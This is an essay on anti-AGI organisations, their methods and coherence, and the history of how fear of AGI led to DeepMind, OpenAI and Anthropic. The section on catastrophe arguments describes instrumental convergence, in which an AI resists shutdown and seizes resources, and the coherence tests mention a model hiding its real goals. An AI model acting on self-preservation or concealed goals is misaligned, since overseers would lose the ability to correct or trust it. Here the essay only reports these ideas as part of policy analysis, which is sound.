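# Anti-AGI organisations: what they do, and whether they can oppose AGI without building it

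## What counts as an anti-AGI organisation, and what would make one coherent

An anti-AGI organisation is a group whose stated aim is to prevent or delay artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The best-known groups are the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California; the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that organises open letters on AI risk; and the campaign groups PauseAI, ControlAI and Stop AI. Some publish technical reports, and others block the doors of AI companies. None of them builds the systems they worry about, which raises the question of whether a group can understand a technology and oppose it effectively while refusing to build it.

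### The terms

Definitions of AGI differ in how much a machine must be able to do. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, requires median human performance on a very broad set of cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and measures them by adapting tests that psychologists use on people. On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, though GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. OpenAI's charter instead defines AGI in economic terms, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

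In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, according to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed. *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (Information Age, 2026) reported several doubts. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales expected to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney thought nobody had a definition stable enough to judge the claim by. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard altogether, on the ground that human cognition is not general in any meaningful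 way. This dispute is awkward for a group that wants to prevent AGI, because if Brockman is right, the group has already failed and can at most stop whatever comes next.

That is one reason to aim at superintelligence, as most proposed bans have done since 2025. But that word has no settled meaning either. Genewein and colleagues define a superintelligent system as one that outperforms thousands of human experts working together for years. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the US Congress in September 2026, sets the threshold far lower. It would prohibit any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities" across a broad range of tasks, along with any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first part of that definition is roughly what DeepMind's researchers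 call AGI. The bill could therefore prohibit a model that a ban based on Genewein and colleagues' definition would allow. If "a broad range" is read loosely, it might even cover models already on sale.

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, like OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Two kinds of research compete for chips at these companies. Capabilities research trains stronger models and tests better methods, while safety research makes the models less likely to cause harm. These definitions follow Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), an economic model of how a developer might divide its computing power. Its baseline scenario allocates 50% to capabilities research, 5% to safety research and 45% to serving customers. Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of research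 a developer is using its chips for, and legitimate safety research can advance capabilities. For instance, a method that gets a model to follow instructions more faithfully makes it safer in some respects and also a better product.

### Why some people expect a catastrophe, and why others do not

The argument for expecting an AI catastrophe starts from MIRI's claim, in its research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), that nobody in the field knows how to ensure that an advanced AI system has goals compatible with human survival. The argument then holds that a system with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources and avoid shutdown, because both would help it achieve that goal. This is called instrumental convergence. A system far more capable than people could then do both despite human resistance. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*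 (2025) traces the worry to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who draw somewhat different conclusions from it. Bostrom, a philosopher, thinks the possible outcomes are so extreme, good or bad, that work on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) has to come first. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, holds that any superintelligence derived from current methods would be uncontrollable and would lead to human extinction.

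Some who reject this think AGI may turn out to be what the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology", with effects about as large as those of the internet or the smartphone, and slow enough for societies to adapt. Genewein and colleagues point out that even if AI did all AI research, experiments and chip-making would still take time, energy and money, which would dampen any explosive growth. Other critics object to the attention given to catastrophe. According to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), virtually all critics of the 2023 open letters on AI risk complained that the letters neglected the harm AI does now. That complaint could be fair even if catastrophe were likely. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that systematically set out the case for doubting the risk itself, although versions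 of that case were common in the popular media.

### Opposing AI and opposing AGI

In November 2025 the newsletter Transformer published *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, and PauseAI supporters complained in the comments about the label "anti-AI". One wrote that "we are anti-AGI, this is COMPLETELY different", and blamed the confusion mostly on lobbyists for large technology companies. Another quoted PauseAI's FAQ, which describes most of its members as techno-optimists and many as people involved in AI development. Transformer added a note that not all the groups in the guide oppose all forms of AI. Fortune (2026) still introduced PauseAI and Stop AI as "anti-AI groups" the following April.

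The supporters have a point, because different measures would satisfy different groups. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems, which would let translation software and today's chatbots carry on. Neither that halt nor a ban on superintelligence would satisfy Stop Gen AI, which objects to generative AI itself (systems that produce text, images and the like). The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) recommend Stop Gen AI for its list of AI-free software and its support groups. The two measures also would not address the grievances in Built In's *Anti-AI Explained*, such as the Algorithmic Justice League's complaint about racial bias in facial recognition, or the campaign by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 70 organisations, against weapons that select targets without human oversight.

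The distinction is clearer in an organisation's aims than in the effects of what it proposes, though. Companies also sell the most powerful general models for ordinary work, so a halt to training them would delay a lot of AI that PauseAI's techno-optimists say they want.

### What the groups do

Each kind of activity comes with a theory of change, which is a group's account of how the activity leads to its goal. Several of these accounts depend on public opinion. PauseAI describes a member of the European Parliament who agreed with its activists but could not act without public support, and it offers to build that support. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives careers advice, makes a fuller case in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026). He says most people in the US, Europe and Australia already think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but the issue is not yet very important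 to them. He argues that the US government could stop the race with little difficulty if that were truly its top priority, because only a few thousand experts know how to pursue superintelligence and the attempt takes tens of billions of dollars' worth of very complex machines.

| Activity | Groups | Theory of change |
|---|---|---|
| Research | MIRI | Show governments that nobody can yet build superintelligence safely, and work out how they could stop it |
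| Treaty drafting | MIRI | Have a workable text ready, with ways for each state to check on the others, for when states want one |
| Lobbying | ControlAI, PauseAI, Future of Life Institute | Convince enough legislators of the danger that they vote for a pause or a ban |
| Protest | PauseAI, Stop AI | Make the danger a public issue that politicians and AI companies cannot ignore |
| Litigation | Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology | Use existing law to make developers stop or slow down |

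The rows overlap. PauseAI both lobbies and holds lawful demonstrations, while Stop AI practises civil disobedience. ControlAI holds no demonstrations and lobbies legislators directly. Its campaign page, *Superintelligent AI*, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligent AI. The groups that litigate include some with broader aims, such as Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. It is listed with PauseAI and ControlAI among the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), but so are trade unions and religious bodies that nobody would call anti-AGI.

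Most of the campaign groups are small. PauseAI, which has a presence in more than 15 countries, puts its total resources since 2023 at $600,000. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, considers grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded part of the field given its urgency, but Gates is not neutral, having once run such a group.

### Three tests of coherence

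Someone who calls an anti-AGI organisation incoherent might mean that its methods do not serve its aim, that it cannot know what it needs to know, or that it speeds up AGI development. An organisation can have one of these problems without the others, so it helps to test for each separately.

The test of means is whether a group's activity, if it went well, would bring AGI's prevention or delay any closer. Stop AI is an example of failure. According to Fortune, the group lost its momentum after a co-founder reportedly proposed abandoning nonviolence and allegedly assaulted one of its leaders. Most cases are harder to judge, because what a group demands can differ from the effect it expects to have. PauseAI US, the American branch, asks for an international treaty but expects most of its impact to come from moving the Overton window, the range of policies that respectable people are willing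 to discuss, so that milder safety measures become possible. By that theory, the group has not failed just because there is no treaty. The theory is reasonable, but it makes failure hard to detect, because almost any change in public debate can be counted as progress. Applying the test fairly therefore means checking which milder measures became law and whether the group helped bring that about.

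The test of evidence is whether a group can learn what it needs to know without building frontier models. Many people in the field have held that safety research requires building them, because developers have unreleased models, training records and enormous computing power that outsiders mostly lack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) partly answers this by arguing that racing harms safety research. If competition doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have half as long to use each generation of models before the next one replaces it, and companies in a race also have reason to move staff from safety to capabilities. This is a good argument, but it does not show that people without any frontier model can do the research, and an organisation like MIRI would need that to be true. Delay also has a drawback, even under favourable assumptions. In Gan's model, slower capabilities research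 gives safety knowledge more time to build up, but it also prolongs the world's exposure to the risks of each model along the way.

How hard this test is to pass depends on what the group claims. A group that drafts rules for inspecting data centres needs to know about chips and buildings, which it can learn about without training any models. A group that argues no present method could control a superintelligence needs to know those methods, many of which are public. The test is harder to pass for claims about a particular new model. A group would fail if, for example, it campaigned on the claim that a company's latest model hides its real goals, when only the company's staff had the access to check.

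The test of net effect is whether a group's work as a whole slows AGI down or speeds it up. Researchers have at least some tools for applying this test to technical work. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) calls the gains in general ability that safety work produces as a side effect "capabilities externalities". It recommends that researchers measure them, for example by checking whether a new safety method also raises a model's accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. Work on anomaly detection, which teaches a system to notice unfamiliar inputs, can pass that check, but much other work may not. *Safetywashing* (2024) describes how capabilities progress gets labelled as safety work because a well-known safety team published it, a company wants to look responsible, or a researcher wants a grant.

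*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) turns the same idea into a rule for a fund that pays for alignment research. The paper measures general capability by the single axis that accounts for most of the variation between models in a table of their scores on many benchmarks. It defines ρ, a number from 0 to 1, as the correlation between the funded work and that axis, so work with ρ = 0 improves safety without affecting capability. The fund pays only for projects whose estimated ρ is below a ceiling, set with some margin under the critical value in the paper's model.

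No such number exists for campaigning, where the side effects depend on what other people decide to do. Yudkowsky has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost anyone, yet Alton recounts in *The end is nigh* that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder, and that Altman has credited him as "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman's remark does not establish how much this sped up AGI development, if at all. Someone else might have founded a similar company a year later, or five years later, and the longer that delay would have been, the larger the failure.

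## 2000 to 2021: fear of AGI as a reason to build it

Yudkowsky's part in the beginnings of DeepMind and OpenAI seems less strange given that Yudkowsky's own organisation set out to hasten AGI. Over the next two decades, many of those most afraid of AGI decided that careful people should build it, or at least work out how to. Others wanted to abandon the technology, but the campaign groups that now argue for stopping did not appear until 2023.

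### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. The institute, which has called itself MIRI since 2013, says its original goal was "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". A common belief at the time was that a machine clever enough to kill everyone would also be clever enough to see that it shouldn't. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) lists this among the confusions of 1998 and says that Yudkowsky also used to say things that now sound confused.

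Between 2000 and 2003 Yudkowsky concluded that a smarter machine would not automatically share human values, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. It still planned to build AGI, but now as a "friendly AI", a system whose other goals would all follow from the goal of benefiting people. This goal was hard to state. A machine that maximised the satisfaction of human preferences might alter people's brains so that they wanted only what was easy to supply. If its builders included most human values but forgot novelty, it might fill the solar system with minds that repeat one excellent experience for ever. Yudkowsky therefore proposed in 2004 that the AI should work out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, and act on that. He called this coherent extrapolated volition.

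Building such a thing seemed more prudent than abstaining because Yudkowsky expected that one system could improve itself and take control of the world within a few years or less. People would then have no time to correct a mistake, and the first such system would matter more than all the later ones. A safe AGI would also have to stop other people's unsafe ones, and a friendly superintelligence looked better suited to that than any government. Even critics of the institute reasoned this way. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested a machine that would only answer questions, but added that the first team to have one could use it to prevent the creation of other AGIs.

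This plan depended more on people than on computers. From 2006 Yudkowsky wrote the essays that led to the web forum LessWrong, and the institute ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. The community that grew up around them included people who feared AGI, people who wanted to build it, and many who did both.

### The case for giving it up

In April 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, argued in Wired (2000) that people should stop developing technologies that are too dangerous and stop pursuing some of the knowledge behind them, which he called relinquishment. He was worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because each might produce things that copy themselves. Nuclear weapons require uranium or plutonium, which has to be mined and refined, but the ideas behind these newer technologies were easy to copy, and companies had strong commercial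 reasons to spread them.

Joy had considered the alternatives. Humanity could flee into space, but that would abandon most people, and the danger might follow those who left. It could also build defences. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a sort of nanotechnological immune system for the planet, but Joy thought it might malfunction and attack the biosphere.

Joy's precedent was biological weapons, which the United States gave up developing without waiting for other countries to do the same. The reasoning was that these weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to copy, so American research would eventually arm America's enemies. The same reasoning applies fairly well to AI, because a thief who copies a trained model avoids nearly all the cost of training it. But the precedent is weaker than Joy made it sound. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972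 and then ran a large secret weapons programme, and the convention had no inspectors to find it.

Joy recognised that verification would be hard, especially where forbidden work was difficult to tell from legitimate work. Nuclear weapons were a fairly easy case, since military and civilian uses were reasonably separate and tests released radioactivity that other countries could measure. Inspectors of the new technologies would have to go into ordinary businesses on an unprecedented scale, and the businesses would resist. He also wanted scientists to take something like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations, even if they would suffer greatly for it.

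The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) answered in October, in *Promise and Peril*, that these developments were inevitable and that ethical guidelines and responsible oversight were the better course. He was willing to give up particular dangerous applications while general research continued. Bostrom's proposal of differential technological development also avoids a general halt. Under it, people would slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. For AI, this means getting safety research ahead of capability research. Someone who thinks AGI is inevitable can accept this, because people may be able to change the order of two discoveries even if they can't prevent either.

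Unfortunately, people can't work out from the principle alone which technologies to slow. Better communication networks might make AGI more dangerous by giving it more machines to reach, or less dangerous if their makers learned to secure them. Some researchers argued for working on AGI as early as possible, while computers were still weak enough to keep progress gradual. If the hardware came first, the software could run at once on millions of fast machines. So the principle, which people now use to argue for a pause, could also be used to argue for starting work on AGI early.

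Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy reviewed these proposals and dozens of others in a 2015 survey of responses to AGI risk. They generally favoured regulation, despite many doubts about enforcing it, because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They rejected relinquishment as not viable because nobody had ever permanently given up a general, multi-use technology like AGI, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect it in future. The writer Bill McKibben had offered examples of relinquishment such as China's withdrawal from seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's from firearms in the 1600s, and the abandonment of the pesticide DDT. Sotala and Yampolskiy replied that China now has a navy, that Japan fought in the Second World War, and that DDT had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not.

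This verdict was sensible in 2015, but it doesn't settle the present question. It concerns giving up a technology "for good", while a ban that ends once researchers have solved alignment might need to last only decades. A country that goes without guns for a century or two has delayed them a great deal, even if it later adopts them. The survey also drew on authors who expected AGI to need far less infrastructure than nuclear weapons and therefore to be easy to develop in secret. With current methods, a frontier model instead requires buildings full of specialised chips. Gwern Branwen, a contributor to the debate, had already noticed that progress in chips depended on a few very expensive factories, which governments could find and regulate. Much of the later work on enforcing a ban starts from that observation.

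### MIRI stops publishing

By 2018 MIRI no longer planned to build AGI itself. It wanted to clear up basic confusions so that whoever did build it would have what MIRI called "an unobstructed view of the problem". MIRI called this work deconfusion, which means making it possible to think about a subject without constantly talking nonsense by accident. Soares's example was infinity. A ten-year-old who asks what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation has a confusion that even the best mathematicians of 1700 shared. Later mathematicians sorted out the concepts, so a student today can avoid it. MIRI's best-known deconfusion result was logical induction, a theory of how a reasoner could assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved. It has no practical use in machine learning, and MIRI did not intend it to have one.

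MIRI's newer work was closer to engineering. Its researchers hoped to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by adjusting their internal numbers in many small steps to reduce error. The alternative would be as broadly applicable but transparent from the start, so that builders could see the resulting system's goals. This was an example of differential technological development, but if it had worked, it would also have been a new way to build general AI.

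MIRI therefore decided to keep most of its results private unless someone made a case for releasing them. Soares explained the worry with two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper bound, to show how large the error could be. It makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing it carries no risk. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but researchers drew on it to discover the machine learning that can. MIRI ought to spread an alignment insight as widely as possible if it was like interval arithmetic, but publishing one that was like probability theory might bring forward the systems MIRI feared, perhaps five or ten years later and by a route nobody had foreseen. MIRI thought it could not tell in advance which kind of insight it had.

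The other reasons were more mundane. Researchers had noticed that they avoided ideas that might prove dangerous, and they reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Writing for outsiders also took time. But Soares expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, get less feedback from outside scientists, and give donors less to judge it by.

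Donors kept funding MIRI. EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a reference entry on a forum for the effective altruism movement, puts its funding from the foundation Open Philanthropy at over $14.7 million by July 2022. But by 2020 MIRI's leaders doubted that either their own research or the field's would succeed in time. It is nearly impossible to judge whether MIRI's secrecy did any good, because that depends on what other people would have done with results they never saw. The secrecy probably reduced the chance that MIRI's research would speed up AGI, but it also left outsiders unable to check whether MIRI knew what it needed to know. That became a handicap once MIRI turned to policy in 2023 and had to persuade people.

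MIRI was not an anti-AGI organisation in 2018. Soares wrote in a footnote that never building AGI would be a tragedy "comparable (on an astronomical scale) to AGI wiping us out". Someone who believes that has a strong reason to want AGI delayed until it is safe, but an equally strong reason to oppose any delay that might become permanent.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The company's slogan was that it would solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else, with no mention of safety. But Legg, at least, also feared AGI. He had earlier proposed an organisation that would fund safe AGI research as a venture capitalist would, backing several teams and dropping those that made no progress. In 2011 he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century. Google bought DeepMind in 2014. According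 to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's concerns over Google DeepMind AI dictatorship revealed in emails from 2016*, DeepMind's success was probably one of the major reasons OpenAI was founded.

The founders' correspondence supports that. Much of it became public through Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it. In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". In that case, he wrote, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". By June he was proposing to create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Musk wrote the following February that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to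 rule the world philosophy".

These emails mix the fear that nobody will be able to control AGI with the fear that the wrong person will. A second developer with different owners may help prevent a dictator from using AGI to take over, since neither developer could then dominate the other. But if nobody can control AGI, a second developer just doubles the number of places where an accident can happen. OpenAI's founders took both fears seriously, though their case for starting a rival company rests mainly on the fear of a dictator.

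OpenAI's December 2015 announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), promised to make AI "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Three weeks later someone wrote to Musk that giving AI away might increase the danger. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, largely agreed. He replied that if a safe AI was harder to build than an unsafe one and progress came suddenly, open publication would help any unscrupulous person with enough hardware. He proposed becoming less open as AI got closer, and said that publishing everything until then was a good way to recruit.

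OpenAI set out its strategy in a charter in 2018. It reasoned that it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence on AGI's effects, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". The founders also saw that this might start a race, so they promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

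The promise was remarkable for a company to make, but OpenAI alone would decide whether a rival's values were good enough, whether the rival was careful, and how close it was to AGI. In April 2026, OpenAI published a new statement, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), which does not include the promise. In it, Altman expects periods in which OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further, which is vaguer and does not involve stepping aside for anyone. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer give way to a safer rival. The old charter, including the promise, was still on the company's website in June, so OpenAI may not have formally withdrawn it, but no competitor could safely rely on it.

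Money also changed the organisation. Before the launch, Musk had wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Computing later cost far more than people. A later message, quoted by a reader in the discussion under *OpenAI Email Archives*, attributes 95% of progress to the ability to run big experiments quickly, which takes a very large cluster of machines. In 2019 OpenAI said it would need to invest billions of dollars, and it created a company whose investors could earn a limited return. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission when it restructured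 as a for-profit business.

### Anthropic

A group of researchers who had left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. Several of them had led the training of GPT-3 and worked on scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably as developers increase their size, data and computing power. They expected rapid progress whether or not they took part. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is their fullest account of why they took part, but it came out two years after the founding and may make their original reasoning look more orderly than it was.

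According to this account, a major reason Anthropic exists is that safety research has to use frontier models. Large models differ in kind from small ones, and some abilities appear without warning. The most serious problems might arise only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods also work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and debate, in which models argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. If future models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only experiments on large models could produce compelling evidence of the danger.

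Anthropic acknowledged that work done for the sake of safety might speed up the arrival of dangerous systems. It generally did not publish its capabilities research. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and waited to offer it to the public until the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. That is real evidence of restraint, and it probably put the company at some disadvantage. But waiting until competitors have nearly caught up lets a company keep pace with the frontier without pushing it forward.

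The account also covers the possibility that safety is essentially unsolvable. Anthropic would then provide evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI. This would make it something like an anti-AGI organisation with better data. Anthropic also warned that such a world might look like a safe one until very powerful systems existed. A company following this plan could therefore keep building in good faith for years, find nothing alarming enough to stop it, and be wrong about the danger. Anthropic delayed a training run in 2026, which shows that it can slow down, though it did not declare the problem unsolvable.

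### Whether a safety organisation must build

The founders' reasons combine into an argument with three premises.

1. The properties that make AI dangerous, and some of the methods for dealing with them, appear only in frontier models.
2. Companies that build frontier models set the norms for the industry and win influence that outsiders lack.
3. If careful people do not build AGI, others will build it anyway.

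The conclusion is that an organisation that cares about safety should build frontier models itself.

The first premise has the most technical support, though much of it comes from the companies. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* says that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. This is hard to interpret, because the company may also have assigned its best researchers to those models. Even if the premise is true, it shows only that safety researchers need access to frontier models, which they might get without training any. A government could, for instance, require developers to admit outside researchers. A builder can reply that such access is limited, that the developer can withdraw it, and that some experiments involve changing how a model is trained from the beginning. That is a fair point about those experiments, but it doesn't explain why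 the world needs another frontier developer when safety researchers could work at an existing one.

A company also has to keep working to maintain its access. *The Checklist*, an essay on what Anthropic would have to do to succeed at safety, begins with keeping up on capabilities, because the safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology. Too little computing power, a botched training run or a missed change of method would endanger that access. If that is right, almost anything that makes Anthropic's models more capable also counts as supporting its safety research, and the first premise never gives the company a reason to stop improving them.

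The obvious worry about influence is that the builder will be the one influenced, because it needs investors, customers and staff with shares, who all gain from speed. In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on that company's account, the software designer and researcher Andy Matuschak objects that the account does not discuss these incentives at all. Matuschak writes that the founders, funders and employees will "face enormous net incentives to accelerate", and that a claim that they will resist needs an extended justification. Matuschak also asks why other companies would pay any attention to Anthropic's safety work. The founders' answer to the incentives was to bind themselves in advance. OpenAI had its charter and a cap on investors' returns, and Anthropic planned public commitments to develop more powerful models only if safety standards could be met, with an outside organisation to evaluate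 both. Such commitments can work for as long as the people who made them want to keep them. OpenAI's record, the longest of any company founded on this argument, is not encouraging.

The third premise is true in the narrow sense that no single group could have prevented AGI in 2015 by staying out, because Google was already funding DeepMind. But "others will build it anyway" doesn't specify when, and a few extra years might be what safety research needs most. The premise also becomes truer each time somebody acts on it. Altman responded to DeepMind by starting OpenAI, and when some of OpenAI's staff came to distrust it, they started another company. One reader of the founders' emails in *OpenAI Email Archives* concludes instead that people should accept that AI will come but not hasten it. A builder can reply that abstaining keeps one's conscience clean but leaves AGI to reckless developers.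 This objection is strong against a group that only abstains, but much weaker against one that also works for a law binding those developers, unless such a law is impossible. Altman's whole plan depended on the assumption that it was impossible, but he gave no argument for this in that email.

### A model of entry

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because a careful builder may add more risk than it removes. In a simple model of this tradeoff, the risk of catastrophe depends on which developer leads when AI becomes dangerous.

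- q is the chance that the careful entrant leads.
- r_o is the risk if another developer leads.
- r_c is the risk if the careful entrant leads.
- a is the risk that the entrant adds by making the race faster.

If the careful group stays out, the risk is r_o. If it enters, the risk is q × r_c + (1 − q) × r_o + a. Subtracting the second from the first shows that entry lowers risk only if

q(r_o − r_c) > a

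The left side is the expected benefit of a safer leader. Suppose an entrant has a one-in-four chance of leading, so q = 0.25, and let r_o = 0.20 and r_c = 0.12. If the entrant led, the risk would fall by two-fifths. But the entrant probably won't lead, so the expected gain is only 0.25 × 0.08 = 0.02. Entry lowers the risk from 20% to 18%, before counting the effect of a faster race. If a is above 0.02, entry makes things worse overall. For example, a faster race that adds three percentage points brings the total to 21%.

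| Illustrative case | q | r_o | r_c | Largest a at which entry does no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| Entrant as likely to lead as not | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Entrant only slightly safer | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.005 |
| Entrant no safer than the rest | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

A defender of Anthropic could object that this leaves out the first two premises. Safety methods and norms that spread to competitors lower the risk even when the entrant loses. Let s be the amount by which the entrant reduces the risk from other developers. The condition then becomes

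q(r_o − r_c) + (1 − q)s > a

When q is 0.25, the competitors are three times as likely to lead as the entrant, so cutting their risk by a percentage point matters three times as much as cutting the entrant's own by the same amount. If s is 0.04, influence contributes 0.03 and being the safer leader contributes 0.02. A careful company that expects to lose the race should therefore care a great deal about whether its rivals copy its safety work, which Matuschak found missing from Anthropic's account.

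The terms are not independent either. An entrant can raise q by spending more and releasing models sooner, but doing so also raises a. If commercial pressure gradually makes the entrant like its competitors, r_c rises towards r_o and the benefit disappears, but any effect its entry had on the race has already happened.

None of these quantities has been measured, but some have more evidence behind them than others. There is reasonable evidence that q is not negligible, since OpenAI and Anthropic both started with far less money than Google and both reached the frontier, though this doesn't establish how likely either is to lead at the dangerous moment. The evidence on r_o and r_c concerns only how companies behave, and doesn't give a probability of catastrophe. Anthropic's decision to hold Claude back in 2022 suggests a gap between it and a typical developer, and OpenAI's removal of "safely"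 from its mission suggests that such gaps can close. The evidence on s is weaker still, because a company can publish a safety method without anyone else adopting it.

There is at least evidence that *a* is above zero. The founders' emails show OpenAI and DeepMind bidding against each other for researchers from the first day, and one reader in *OpenAI Email Archives* argues that OpenAI's founding dramatically intensified a race in which DeepMind had no real competitor before. That is an opinion, and nobody can test what would have happened without OpenAI. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote that they were worried about this effect, but neither group published an estimate of it. In the example, *a* would have to stay below two percentage points.

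For a group that refuses to build, q is zero and the condition becomes s > a. The group gives up the chance to be the safer leader, so it can do good only by changing what other people do, through research, persuasion or law. Its a is probably small, but Yudkowsky's early career is a reason not to assume it is zero.

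## 2022: the argument over slowing AI down

Before 2022, most people who feared AGI did not try to stop it. They worked on alignment, took care not to speed AI up, or joined AI companies because they believed careful people had to build AGI first. Three pieces questioned this in 2022, one by the LessWrong user lc in April, one by the blogger Scott Alexander in August, and one by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts in December. Alexander mostly explained why people had held back, while lc and Grace argued that people had dismissed slowing AI down too quickly.

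### Why so few people tried

Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) describes a double standard. People had spent about fifteen years trying to design a godlike AI of perfect goodness, but when that proved too hard and someone suggested stopping the dangerous AI instead, they answered that coordinating so many people was unrealistic. Grace acknowledges that this account is one person's impression of one part of the field. Grace had no strong view on whether any particular attempt to slow AI was a good idea, but thought the first guess should be "probably".

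Part of the explanation is social. In *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*, an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), Alexander imagines oil companies and environmentalists as one "fossil fuel community" whose members all go to the same parties. AI was like that, with two of the biggest safety teams working at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. AI Impacts' *The Broader Fossil Fuel Community* adds that both sides wanted a technological utopia and saw AI as the best tool for building it, whereas environmentalists rarely feel that way about oil.

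Grace suspected some less respectable motives too. People who expect AI to cure ageing might die before the cure arrives if AI is delayed. Some people disliked being on the same side as the Luddites or found AI research too interesting to give up, and others associated the phrase "slow down AI" with sabotage. Grace also noticed that people tended to treat any force, however small, as unlimited, and so counted a temporary delay as no delay.

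One commenter on lc's post also had a more strategic reason for having argued for years against calling for bans. Governments struggle to limit emissions even though climatologists agree about the harm, and the commenter thought limiting AI would be harder because the only acknowledged experts worked in the industry. Advocates therefore had to persuade the industry first, and antagonising it would not help. The commenter abandoned this position after moving their median date for AGI from about 2040 to about 2030. They had also stopped believing that a ban would get easier as AGI came closer.

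### The comparison with Iran

The LessWrong post compares AGI to an Iranian nuclear weapon from Israel's point of view. Israel has missile defences but does not trust them to stop everything, so it also tries to delay the weapon through sanctions, sabotage and encouraging scientists to defect. An Israeli strategist would not be swayed by the argument that Iran will get the bomb eventually. That might never happen, or might happen after everyone now living in Israel has died, and each year of delay gives millions of people another year of life. In this comparison, alignment research is the missile defence. The less someone trusts it, the more effort they should put into delay, yet lc found that even people who expected alignment to fail were hardly trying to delay AGI.

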